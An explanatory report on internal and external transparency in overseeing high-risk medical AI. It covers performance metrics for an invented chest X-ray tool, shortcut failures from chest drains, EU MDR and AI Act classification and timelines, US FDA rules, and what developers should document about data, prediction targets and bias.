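# Internal and external transparency in the oversight of high-risk medical AI

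## What internal and external transparency mean in medical AI

Medical AI is software that learns from patient data to do part of a clinical task, such as finding disease on a scan or predicting which patients will get worse. The people who depend on it can rarely inspect it, so they rely on the developer's transparency. This term covers both what the developer records while building and testing the software and how much of that record the developer shares.

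Internal transparency means that the developer keeps records that let its own staff reconstruct what they did, why, and with what result. External transparency means disclosing information about the system to parties outside the developer, in confidence or in public. A file that only a regulator reads therefore counts as external transparency. The developer is whoever builds the system and puts it on the market. The deployer is the hospital, clinic or insurer that uses it.

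Both kinds of transparency serve oversight, the ability of someone other than the builders to examine a system, judge it and force a change. Oversight is most needed for systems that the EU AI Act classes as high-risk, which include most AI medical devices that need outside certification. A developer can keep excellent records without showing them to anyone, but it can hardly be transparent to outsiders without records, because nobody could trace its published claims back to evidence.

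Three national regulators share a definition of transparency that mainly covers external transparency. *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote with Health Canada and Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), defines transparency as the degree to which appropriate information about a device is clearly communicated to the relevant audiences. That information includes the device's intended use, development, performance and, "when available", its logic. The guidance covers record-keeping only indirectly. It recommends that developers describe the gaps in their training data, which they can do only if somebody has noted those gaps.

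### How explainability differs

Much of the debate about opaque AI is about explainability, the attempt to show why a model gave a particular output. For instance, a tool might shade the part of an X-ray that most influenced the result. The three regulators treat explainability as one aspect of transparency.

*Bridging the Transparency Gap* (Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer, 2023) gives the example of a linear regression that projects a country's population from past figures. A reasonably skilled person can look at the regression and see how the data lead to the answer. A layperson will probably learn nothing from the same weights until some further technique turns them into an explanation. Neural networks have millions of parameters and no such readable form, so explanations of their outputs usually come after the fact and may distort the causal path to the model's answer.

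Even a faithful explanation would leave most of an overseer's questions unanswered. For example, shading the areas of one patient's X-ray that influenced the tool's output does not show how many sick patients the tool misses, or whether the developer changed it last month. Gyevnar and colleagues attribute the confusion about transparency to a difference in purpose. Research on explainable AI treats transparency as a property of the algorithm and a goal in itself, whereas EU law treats it as a means to other ends, especially accountability.

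Kiseleva, Kotzinos and De Hert (2022) argue in *Transparency of AI in Healthcare as a Multilayered System of Accountabilities* that the developer of an opaque model can still explain and document the data and the human decisions around it, even if the algorithm itself is hard to explain. They compare this to a doctor prescribing a drug, who tells the patient about its benefits and side effects but leaves out the chemical formula.

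Explaining why one output was wrong can still help staff find the cause. In *Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems*, Bagave, Westberg and colleagues (2025) include explainability among several tools for accountability, along with measures such as logging where data came from. They also cite the view that transparency as a whole is necessary but not sufficient for accountability.

### Other meanings of the same words

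Laws, guidance and research papers use these terms inconsistently. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) groups explainability, traceability and disclosure to users as parts of the transparency that Article 13 of the Act requires. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) lists system documentation, risk disclosure and third-party access as separate measures.

The terms "internal" and "external" are the most likely source of error. This report draws the boundary between them around the developer, while Kiseleva and colleagues draw it around the healthcare system and add a third term. They took the pair from earlier writing on hospitals, in which "internal" meant openness among a hospital's staff and "external" meant openness toward patients.

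| Layer in Kiseleva and colleagues | Who informs whom | Term used here |
|---|---|---|
| Insider | The developer informs itself | Internal transparency |
| Internal | The developer informs healthcare professionals | External transparency |
| External | Healthcare professionals inform patients | External transparency |

The match is not exact. Their insider layer requires more than records, because the developer must also understand the system and its decisions. Their internal layer can include public authorities, which count as outsiders here. But their account of how the layers depend on one another applies unchanged. Developers must understand the system before they can inform doctors, who need that information before they can inform patients. In turn, patients' needs determine what doctors must find out, and doctors' needs determine what developers must supply.

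### An invented example and its performance figures

A hypothetical tool flags suspected collapsed lung on chest X-rays. Its developer built it with images from three hospitals and tested it on 1,000 X-rays, 60 of which show a collapsed lung. The developer reports a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. These figures are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

Sensitivity is the share of sick patients whom a test flags. Specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it leaves unflagged, "healthy" here meaning only free of the condition in question. Together with the 60 positive cases, the two percentages fix every number in the test:

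| | Collapsed lung | No collapsed lung | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 48 | 94 | 142 |
| Not flagged | 12 | 846 | 858 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

The tool misses 12 of the 60 collapsed lungs and raises 94 false alarms. The developer chooses the score at which the tool raises a flag, and a lower threshold would catch more collapsed lungs but also cause more false alarms.

A radiologist looking at a flag wants to know something else, namely how likely it is to be right. That is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have the condition. Here it is 48 out of 142, or about 34%, so roughly two flags in three are false. It depends on how common the condition is:

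positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Suppose a hospital runs the tool on all its chest X-rays and only 1% of them show a collapsed lung, against 6% in the test. Among 1,000 X-rays, the tool would catch 8 of 10 cases and raise 99 false alarms. The positive predictive value falls to about 7%, although the tool has not changed. If the developer discloses sensitivity and specificity but omits the prevalence in its test set, the hospital cannot anticipate this drop.

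Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for any of these figures. The tool classifies 894 of the 1,000 X-rays correctly, or 89.4%, while a tool that never flagged anything would reach 94%. The number of positive cases also matters, because with only 60, a standard 95% confidence interval for the sensitivity runs from about 68% to 88%.

None of this establishes how the tool would perform at a fourth hospital. To find out, the developer needs external validation, which means testing the tool on patients from sites that were not involved in its development. Lui and Wang (2026), in *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries*, note that patients, equipment, workflow and operating conditions can differ between sites. A large test set from the original three hospitals would narrow the confidence interval but would not show how the tool performs elsewhere.

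### From record to action

Oversight requires transparency because correcting a problem usually takes four steps, each of which has failed in practice. Someone records a fact, someone discloses it to a person able to judge it, that person judges it, and someone with the power to act does so. Outside testing can recover some undisclosed facts, but how far it could replace disclosure is disputed.

The example of collapsed lung shows why recording matters. Doctors treat the condition by inserting a chest drain, a tube that shows up on X-rays. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) describes a dataset in which most of the X-rays labelled as collapsed lung contained a drain, so those patients were already being treated and at much less risk. The model did far worse on patients without drains, the ones who mattered most, than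 its overall result suggested.

The invented tool could have the same hidden fault. Suppose 40 of its 60 positive X-rays show drains, and the tool catches 38 of those but only 10 of the 20 without drains. Its sensitivity is still 80% overall, but 50% for untreated patients. If the developer never recorded which images show drains, its own staff cannot detect this gap from the test results.

Reconstructing such a record afterwards takes work and gives an imperfect result. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) studied the problem in CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays that has no drain labels of its own. The researchers obtained labels for some images from another group, trained a second model to spot drains in the rest, and discarded the images on which it was unsure. The second model scored 0.84 on a test of 60 images, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Look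 What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) reports signs of the same shortcut in a newer model. Among X-rays without a collapsed lung, the model gave higher confidence scores to those showing a drain.

Information can also be recorded but not made public. Someone asked the MHRA under freedom-of-information law for material about Babylon Health, a company whose symptom-checking chatbot served NHS patients. The MHRA replied that the Enterprise Act 2002 prohibited it from releasing information it had received about a business in the course of its work, so only the regulator could judge the material.

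Gaps in what the public can see are common in the United States too. According to *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, the public summaries for 95.5% of devices did not report the demographics of study patients, and those for 91.3% did not report a bias assessment. Lui and Wang caution that what manufacturers submit, what the FDA evaluates and what the public can read are three different bodies of information. An omission from the public summary therefore does not prove that the developer never did the analysis, but it leaves a hospital deciding whether to buy the device in much the same position as if the analysis had not been done.

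Disclosure also needs readers who can evaluate it. Since January 2025, US rules have required certified health-record software to give users 31 facts about any predictive tool it offers, including its intended use, training data and validation. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared these summaries, known as model cards, to a nutrition label. In October 2026 the federal office that runs the certification programme finalised a rule that drops the requirement from 28 December. One reason it gave, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), was that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care.

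Some objectors answered that the cards' real readers were hospital governance, procurement and safety teams. Both sides may well be right, since a purchasing committee has time to appraise a validation study and a doctor on a night shift does not. But unless the committees were in fact reading the cards, the objection is a stronger argument for delivering the information better than for keeping the cards as they were. From 28 December, a committee that wants the same information will have to ask for it in its own contract.

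In the case of the Babylon chatbot, everything was in place except action. David Watkins, an NHS cancer specialist, recorded the chatbot apparently failing to recognise heart attacks from obvious symptoms. He posted the videos online and, as The BMJ reported, had been raising concerns about such chatbots with regulators since 2017. Babylon labelled him a "troll", according to The Independent, and said that only 20 of his 2,400 tests had exposed genuine errors. That is under 1%, but the rate means little unless we know how dangerous each error was.

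Two MHRA directors eventually wrote to Watkins that his concerns "are all valid and ones that we share". Patient Safety Learning's *Regulator reveals ‘concerns’ over Babylon’s ‘chatbot’* reported that thousands of patients were using the tool. Babylon had told The BMJ that it met all current regulations, and Watkins thought the regulations themselves had a gap. The regulator's agreement did not give him or any patient a way to get the chatbot changed.

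### Who oversees, and what they need to know

Different overseers need different parts of the record. For the invented X-ray tool, the main needs would be these:

| Overseer | What they need to know |
|---|---|
| The developer's own quality staff | Which images trained and tested each version, who approved each change, what went wrong |
| Notified bodies, the independent organisations that EU states authorise to assess devices before sale | Whether the evidence supports the claimed 80% and 90% for the tool's intended purpose |
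| Regulators | The same evidence on request, plus failures and changes after sale |
| Hospitals | Performance on patients and X-ray machines like their own, the likely number of false alarms, how to run a local test |
| Clinicians | When to use the tool, when to distrust it, where to report a fault |
| Patients | That AI played a part in their care, how much weight it had, what the alternatives are |
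| Researchers | Enough data or access to repeat the test and split the results by patient group |
| Courts | Which version was running, what the developer knew at the time, what it told the hospital |

Some of these overseers do not know they have the role. *AI in healthcare*, the law firm Browne Jacobson's summary of findings from a British national commission, reports that many clinicians do not know that the Yellow Card scheme, the country's channel for reporting problems with medical products, already covers AI devices. In each group the commission consulted, between 77% and 88% of respondents thought the law on liability was insufficient or had significant gaps, which weakens the courts as a backstop.

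Courts can still make records public. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, is running a pilot in six states in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatment in advance. In the first three months, the agency in charge sent compliance demands to four of its six AI vendors without announcing it. Nonalgorithmic reports that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, obtained the records through a lawsuit. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84% after human clinicians reviewed the rest.

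## Working out which rules apply and who the overseers are

Which overseers have power over a medical AI system depends on how the law classifies it, and the developer makes the first classification. In the EU, both device law and the AI Act apply. Device law consists of the Medical Devices Regulation (MDR) and the In Vitro Diagnostic Medical Devices Regulation (IVDR), which covers tests on samples such as blood. The AI Act covers AI in every sector but relies on device law to determine which medical products count as high-risk, so developers start with device law.

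### Is the software a medical device?

Software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, treating, monitoring or predicting disease. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), COM(2025) 1023, lists medical apps as examples alongside sticking plasters and pacemakers. The intended purpose is the manufacturer's own statement of what the system is for, on which patients, by whom and in what setting. Software that flags suspected collapsed lung is therefore a device, while software that only books the X-ray appointment is not, even though a lost booking can also harm a patient.

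Developers have some control over their own classification because it depends on the intended purpose they state. A company can offer a general chatbot, state that it has no medical purpose, and stay outside device law even if people ask it about their chest pain. But under the MDR, the intended purpose includes advertising claims, so a disclaimer does not exempt a company whose advertisements promise a diagnosis.

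Some AI Act duties still apply to such a chatbot. Article 50 requires companies to make clear to people that they are dealing with an AI. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026, despite the delay to other parts of the Act, according to the law firm COBALT. If the same company built both the chatbot and the general-purpose model it runs on, the EU's AI Office supervises the chatbot, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). No one is required to check the chatbot's medical accuracy before release.

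### Does it need a notified body?

The MDR sorts devices into four risk classes: I, IIa, IIb and III. Manufacturers of most Class I devices certify their own products. A notified body must assess devices in Class IIa and above before they are sold. The European Commission counted 51 notified bodies under the MDR and 19 under the IVDR in December 2025.

A provision called Rule 11 assigns software to these classes. BVMed (2026), the German medical technology association, set out its wording in a presentation, which comes down to this:

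| What the software does | Class under Rule 11 |
|---|---|
| Informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment | IIa |
| Informs decisions that could cause serious deterioration or lead to surgery | IIb |
| Informs decisions that could cause death or irreversible deterioration | III |
| Monitors bodily processes | IIa, or IIb for vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger |
| Anything else | I |

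Article 6(1) of the AI Act builds on the result. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by a law in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and if that product needs a third-party assessment. Annex I includes the MDR and the IVDR. The law firm Taylor Wessing concludes that the vast majority of AI devices are high-risk for this reason, and that only a narrow group, such as certain Class I devices, may not be. Bitkom's *Medical devices and in vitro diagnostics* (2026), a position paper from Germany's digital industry association, objects that Rule 11 puts software in higher classes than its risk justifies.

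The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed the meaning of "safety component". An AI feature that only makes a scanner more convenient or efficient no longer counts as one, unless its failure would endanger somebody. This change helps scanner manufacturers but not the developer of the invented X-ray tool, because that tool is itself the product.

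The tool's class is debatable. A collapsed lung can kill, which points to Class III. The developer might argue that a radiologist reads every image anyway and the tool only changes the order, which would support Class IIb. The class affects how closely the notified body examines the tool, but the tool is high-risk under the AI Act either way.

### If not, does Annex III list it?

Software that needs no notified body can still be high-risk under Article 6(2), which covers the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act. Several of them concern healthcare:

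- sorting emergency calls, dispatching ambulances and triaging emergency patients
- deciding, for a public authority, who is eligible for benefits and services, including healthcare
- assessing risk and setting prices for health and life insurance

The Medicare pilot, in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatment, would probably fall under the second of these if a public insurer in the EU ran it.

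Oversight of these systems is lighter than one might expect from the label "high-risk". For all the healthcare uses in Annex III, the developer assesses its own compliance without a notified body. A developer can also conclude that a listed system is not high-risk because it poses no significant risk, for example if it performs only a narrow procedural task. This exception does not apply if the system profiles people. The developer must document its reasoning before selling the system, and that internal record may be the only thing a regulator can examine.

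A system can also qualify by both routes. Software that ranks emergency patients by urgency informs treatment decisions, so Rule 11 puts it in Class IIa or higher, and Annex III also lists it. The two routes have different start dates, so the developer would be wise to work to the earlier one.

### When the AI Act's duties begin

The Digital Omnibus has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. It postponed the high-risk duties by 16 months for Annex III systems and by a year for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament and Council said they did this mainly because the technical standards were late and member states had not set up the bodies needed to assess and supervise these systems.

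| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 26 May 2021 and 26 May 2022 | The MDR and then the IVDR take effect |
| 2 August 2026 | Article 50 duties begin, including telling people they are dealing with an AI |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties begin for Annex III systems |
| 31 December 2027 or 2028, depending on class | The MDR's transitional period for older devices ends |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for AI in regulated products, including medical devices |
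| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for high-risk systems meant for public authorities |

Orrick adds that an Annex III system already on the market before 2 December 2027 comes under the new duties only if the developer substantially modifies it afterwards. A company could therefore launch a triage tool in November 2027 and avoid the duties as long as it made only minor changes. How much this matters depends on how often the company needs to retrain the model and which changes regulators accept as minor.

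Until August 2028, device law is the main constraint on medical AI. Under the MDR and the IVDR, manufacturers must already compile technical documentation, produce clinical evidence, and monitor their devices after sale. Data protection law governs their use of patient records throughout.

The new overseers are not ready. BVMed's *AI Omnibus and MDR Revision* complains that member states have yet to designate the responsible authorities and that no notified bodies authorised under the AI Act are available. Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, warns that its members may need a new designation even though they already assess the same products. It expects the procedure to open in early 2027 at the earliest, which would leave less than two years to designate the bodies and assess the devices. That warning is credible because a shortage of notified bodies also caused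 bottlenecks when the MDR and the IVDR took effect, as the European Commission concedes. The EU has since extended the transitional periods for older devices more than once.

### Should device law replace the AI Act's direct duties?

The timetable could still change for medical devices, because EU lawmakers have reopened the question of whether the AI Act should apply to them directly. The dispute is about the two sections of Annex I. The AI Act's high-risk duties apply directly to products under the laws in Section A, alongside those laws. Hardly any of these duties apply directly to products under the laws in Section B, but the Commission has to take the AI Act's requirements into account when it writes further rules under those laws.

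Medical devices are in Section A. In March 2026 the European Parliament voted by a large majority to move them to Section B as part of the Omnibus, Medical Device Network reported. The Council, which represents the member states, refused, and its position prevailed in the deal of 7 May. Machinery did move to Section B. Article 4 of COM(2025) 1023, the Commission's separate proposal to reform device law, would move medical devices and in-vitro tests there too.

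MedTech Europe, which represents device manufacturers, wants the move. It argued in *AI Act deal lands* (2026) that the MDR and the IVDR already set rigorous requirements, so a second set of requirements adds cost and may delay patients' access to new technology without making anyone safer. Its *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* gives the example of software that helps pathologists detect cancer. The developer already has to prove clinical validity and monitor safety throughout the product's life, and a separate assessment of the AI part would repeat that work.

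The TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's technical inspection companies, opposes the move. In its September 2026 press release *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR*, Mathea Essinger of its Brussels office said that the device reform must not be used to remove the AI rules under the pretext of cutting red tape. Both associations have money at stake, since MedTech Europe's members pay for assessments and TÜV companies sell them.

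Groups without that interest have raised similar concerns. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) warned that devices in Section B would keep the name "high-risk" but lose any meaningful high-risk duties. The Bundesärztekammer (2026), the German Medical Association, is worried that patients will have less protection for a time if the AI Act's requirements stop applying before device law contains replacements.

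Part of MedTech Europe's argument is weaker than it looks because, as Team-NB points out, the AI Act already provides for a single integrated assessment, in which the notified body checks the AI requirements along with the device requirements. So the pathology developer would not face a second procedure. Team-NB also expects the requirements to be the same in either section, because lawmakers would copy them into the MDR and the IVDR. Sebastian Fischer of the testing company TÜV SÜD gave RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, a similar reading of the Commission's proposal.

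The disagreement is largely about whether the AI Act's rules would be copied into the MDR completely and on time. The Bundesärztekammer would accept the move only if lawmakers included the requirements for high-risk systems and Article 26, which sets duties for deployers, such as assigning trained people to oversee the system and keeping its logs. Article 26 could easily be left out because the MDR mostly addresses manufacturers. Without it, a hospital would have fewer legal duties to monitor how the X-ray tool performs on its own patients.

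As a compromise, the Omnibus lets the Commission use a delegated act, a type of secondary legislation, to limit an AI Act duty where device law already gives equivalent protection. Orrick gives the deadline for that act as 2 August 2028, the day the duties for devices begin. A developer could therefore spend two years preparing for a requirement that the Commission removes at the last moment.

COM(2025) 1023 is still going through the legislature. Parliament's public health committee voted on it on 3 December 2026 and largely kept the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The TÜV-Verband criticised the committee's position for allowing exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks. The Council adopted its own position on 8 December, and the TÜV-Verband objected in *Medizinprodukte* that this too would lower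 the safety requirements for AI. If that is right, the member states have softened the position they held in May, although an opponent's press release is weak evidence of how much.

Parliament planned to vote on its position in early 2027, according to a paper from the Council of the EU (2026). Parliament and the Council must then agree on a final text, and devices stay in Section A unless and until that text takes effect.

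The same proposal would rewrite Rule 11, as BVMed notes, which could matter as much as the move to Section B. High-risk status under Article 6(1) depends on whether a device needs a notified body, so software that a new Rule 11 moved down to Class I would generally stop being high-risk under that article.

### The United States

The AI Act applies to any developer that puts a system on the EU market, wherever the company is based (Article 2, in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). An American company that sells in both the US and the EU therefore has to classify its software under each jurisdiction's rules.

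US law has no general category of high-risk AI. The nearest equivalent is a medical device that the FDA reviews before sale. As in the EU, whether software is a device depends on its intended use. Most AI devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance, in which the developer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already lawfully on sale. Substantial equivalence does not establish that the product improves patients' health.

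Some software that supports clinical decisions is exempt from FDA review. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, it has to meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests and monitoring equipment.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
- It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional.
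- The professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, and so does not have to rely primarily on the software.

The last condition requires external transparency for the exemption. A developer that shows clinicians the basis for its tool's recommendations can avoid showing its evidence to the FDA. The clinician then takes over part of the regulator's job, usually with less time and less information about how the tool performed in testing.

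Other predictive tools are part of certified health-record software, for which the model-card requirement ends on 28 December. Certification does not determine whether a tool is a medical device. A model that predicts deterioration from a patient's record may need FDA review or may qualify for the exemption, whoever supplies the health-record software. AI that helps an insurer decide on coverage, as in the Medicare pilot, generally falls outside device law.

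### Models that hospitals build for themselves

When a hospital builds a model for its own patients, it is both the developer and the deployer, so there is no buyer to ask for evidence. Often there is no outside assessor either.

Article 5(5) of the MDR exempts devices that a health institution makes and uses only in-house from most of the regulation, including assessment by a notified body. To qualify, the hospital must work under a suitable quality management system, justify why no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs, publish a declaration about the device, and review experience from clinical use. It must also give the national authority information on request, and it may not pass the device to another institution. Since no notified body is required, the most natural reading of Article 6(1) of the AI Act is that an in-house model is not high-risk under that article.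 It could still be high-risk under Annex III if, for example, the hospital uses it to triage emergency patients.

The rules are less clear in the United States, because the FDA's system of premarket review developed around products that companies sell. According to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner now at the American Enterprise Institute, proposed in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2026 that Congress create a specific framework for models that academic medical centres develop and use. He argues that these models should be regulated, but not under the rules for commercial devices. Three experts RAPS interviewed supported the plan.

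There is a reasonable case for treating these models differently, because a hospital that tests a model on its own patients has less need to worry about whether the results carry over to other sites. But local testing might not reveal the fault with chest drains, because the hospital's test images would contain the same drains as its training images. Someone outside the team still has to ask how the model performs on untreated patients. Gottlieb's framework would also need to specify what happens when one centre shares its model with another, since the second hospital is then in much the same position as a buyer.

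### The chest X-ray tool under each regime

The invented tool can fall under quite different rules depending on who builds it and what they say it is for:

| Version of the tool | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| A company sells it to hospitals to flag X-rays for radiologists | Class IIb or III device that a notified body assesses; AI Act high-risk duties from 2 August 2028 | Class II device that needs FDA clearance before sale |
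| The company also markets it for triaging emergency patients | The same, and Annex III applies too, from 2 December 2027 | Still a device; the new use may need its own clearance |
| The company supplies it inside health-record software | The same as the first version | Still a device, because it analyses images |
| A hospital builds it and uses it only in-house | MDR Article 5(5) applies, with no notified body; probably not high-risk under Article 6(1) | Unsettled; the gap that Gottlieb wants Congress to fill |

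Britain has no counterpart to the AI Act. The MHRA would oversee the tool under medical device law, which a national commission has recently examined.

The first two versions could run on identical code. A sales team that starts recommending the tool to emergency departments can therefore change the tool's legal status even if no engineer changes the code. To notice this, the developer needs a dated record of the intended purpose and the reasoning behind each classification, and somebody has to check new marketing claims against that record.

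## Recording the design and the data

The record a developer keeps for its own staff starts with decisions that nobody can recover from the finished software, such as what the model predicts, which designs the team rejected and which patients supplied the data. Much of this also belongs in the technical documentation, which the developer uses to show that the system complies with the law.

Article 11 of the AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, requires developers to draw up technical documentation before sale and keep it up to date. Annex IV lists what it must contain, and Article 10 sets rules for the data. The MDR has its own list, which starts with the device's intended purpose and users, as Advisera's *Annex 2* shows. That list also requires enough information for a reader to understand the design stages, but it does not mention training data.

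A medical device needs only one file to cover both the AI Act and EU medical device law. *MDCG 2025-6* (2025), the European Commission's joint guidance, encourages manufacturers to extend the file they already have, according to a 2026 summary of the same title by OpenRegulatory, a software vendor. Manufacturers must still add the information newly required by the AI Act, including where the data came from and how well the data represent the patients. Smaller companies may use a simplified form, which the Commission must draw up and notified bodies must accept.

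The Commission could still narrow these duties before they begin for medical devices in August 2028. The Omnibus gives it until 2 August 2027 to do so, a year earlier than the date in Orrick's summary. Waiting for that decision would be risky because a tool on sale in 2028 may be trained on data its developer is collecting now, and by then the team may not remember why it left a hospital out of the data.

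| Entry | Where the law asks for it | What an overseer could not answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Annex IV(1)(a); MDR Annex II(1.1) | Do the data and tests match the patients the tool is for? |
| Prediction target | Article 10(2)(d); Annex IV(2)(b) | Does a high score mean illness, or something that usually accompanies it? |
| Rejected alternatives | Annex IV(2)(b), under rationale and trade-offs; MDR Annex II(3)(a), in general terms | Did the developer know of a safer design? |
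| Data sources | Article 10(2)(b); Annex IV(2)(d) | Are this hospital's patients and machines like those in the data? |
| Selection | Annex IV(2)(d) | Which patients did the developer leave out? |
| Labelling | Article 10(2)(c); Annex IV(2)(d) | Who decided that an image showed disease, and how often were they wrong? |
| Gaps | Article 10(2)(h) | For which patients is the evidence thin? |
| Known biases | Article 10(2)(f) and (g) | Did the developer look, and what did it change? |

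### What the tool is for and what the model predicts

The intended purpose comes first because Article 10 requires data that are relevant and sufficiently representative "in view of the intended purpose". A vague purpose makes this test easy to pass. If the invented X-ray tool's recorded purpose is that it "supports the reading of chest X-rays", almost any chest X-ray is relevant. If the recorded purpose is instead to flag untreated collapsed lung in adult hospital patients, so that radiologists read those images first, an overseer can see that X-rays with a chest drain are poor evidence.

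The next entry is the prediction target, the quantity that the model learns to predict. It often differs from what users want to know, because hospital and insurance records may contain no direct measure of it. The developer then picks a proxy, and this choice can matter more than anything else in the design.

In the best-known example, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, 2019) studied commercial software that helped US health systems choose patients for care-management programmes. These programmes give people with complex needs extra help, such as a dedicated nurse. The software scored patients from their insurance claims and did not use race. At the hospital studied, it automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile.

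The researchers had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015, and compared each patient's score with their health. Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for White patients. In a simulation that removed this gap, the proportion of Black patients among those the software automatically put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

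The cause was the software's target, which was how much each patient would cost over the following year. It predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients, so a test of that accuracy would not have revealed the problem. But the health system spent roughly $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care.

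The team then trained new models on the same data and changed only the target. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted cost and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that, at equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. A target that combined health with cost cut this excess to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

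Naming the target would not have prevented this, because cost was a common choice for such software and a plausible one, as sick people tend to cost more. The useful entry would have been the assumption that equally sick patients cost the same, with a check of whether that was true. Article 10(2)(d) now requires developers to formulate such assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent".

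Kulkarni and Visweswaran (2026), in *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine*, warn that hospital admissions are another poor proxy for illness. People who struggle to get care are admitted less often, so a model can wrongly rate them as low-risk. A model's inputs can have the same problem. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, are less accurate for some racial groups, and a model trained on their readings may repeat the error.

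### Designs that the developer rejected

Annex IV requires developers to document the key design choices, "including the rationale and assumptions made", and the decisions about trade-offs. It does not explicitly require them to document rejected alternatives, but they cannot explain a trade-off without describing the alternatives.

Kulkarni and Visweswaran cite a study of 56 algorithms for detecting abnormal heart rhythms, which found a 39% difference in accuracy between Black and Asian subjects even though aggregate results were similar. When the researchers retrained their own model with an added constraint to narrow differences by race, sex and age, bias fell significantly and overall performance fell modestly.

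One developer might try that constraint and reject it because performance dropped too much, while another might never try it. Their finished products could look identical, and only a record of the rejected version and its results would let a notified body tell an informed decision from an omission.

Developers have a reason to leave rejected alternatives out of the file, because a note that the team knew of a safer design would be awkward in court after an injury. This is an argument for recording the reasons for a choice at the time, when they are most credible. It is also why assessors should be suspicious of a file in which every decision seems to have had only one option.

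### Where the data came from

Besides the names of the hospitals, a source entry needs the information Article 10 calls for: how the developer collected the data and, for personal data, the original purpose of collecting them. For example, an X-ray archive built up through a hospital's routine care contains only the patients whom doctors decided to X-ray, not everyone with chest pain.

The dates of the data also matter. *The AI cycle of health inequity and digital ageism* (van Kolfschooten, 2023) illustrates this with Eurostat figures on people aged 65 to 74. In 2015, 24.5% of them had recently looked for health information online, and by 2022 about 36% had. A model trained on the 2015 figures would underestimate how many older patients a digital service could reach.

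Selection entries record who was eligible and whom the developer excluded. In *Before the Clinic*, Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher (2025) recommend that the record cover patients' demographics, other illnesses and clinical characteristics, along with every inclusion and exclusion criterion. Exclusions that seem technical can remove a particular kind of patient. For example, if the team behind the X-ray tool discards blurred images, it may lose many of the people who were too ill or breathless to keep still.

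Labelling deserves the same detail because a label is a judgement. The label "collapsed lung" might mean that a radiologist marked the image for this project, that software found the words in an old report, or that a CT scan confirmed the diagnosis. Searching reports with software takes little effort, but the software can misread a phrase such as "no sign of collapsed lung". An overseer who does not know how the images were labelled cannot tell whether a high score means that the model's output matches the true diagnosis or only the software's labels.

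Some faults lie outside the dataset. Writing about the draft AI Act, van Kolfschooten argued that EU rules dealt with technical bias but not with bias from the context of use. A service that makes patients enter their symptoms online, for example, puts many older people at a disadvantage however good its data are. Article 10(4) requires data that take account of the "contextual" setting, but this requirement covers only the data. The design assumptions are a better place to record the problem, because Annex IV requires developers to state what they assumed about the people on whom they intend the system to be used.

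### Checking for bias with sensitive data

Developers need data on patients' ethnicity to check whether a tool works equally well for different ethnic groups, but data protection law treats such data as especially sensitive. Article 4a, which the Omnibus added, allows developers of high-risk systems to use it to find and correct bias when no other data would be enough. The article replaces a permission in Article 10 and extends it to other AI systems and to deployers. It applies before the high-risk duties begin, so that developers can prepare.

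The conditions make the written record unusually important. The developer must not share the data with other parties and must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. An overseer who arrives two years later may therefore be unable to repeat the check. The developer has to record why the sensitive data were strictly necessary. A useful entry would also give the size of each group, the method, and the results before and after the correction.

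### Describing data below the level of the diagnosis

Even accurate labels can hide a serious fault in a dataset if they are too coarse. The 2019 study of hidden stratification by Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues that described the problem with chest drains also measured how large the effect could be. The researchers trained a model on public chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health. A radiologist then reviewed the test images labelled "collapsed lung" and found a drain in about 80% of them.

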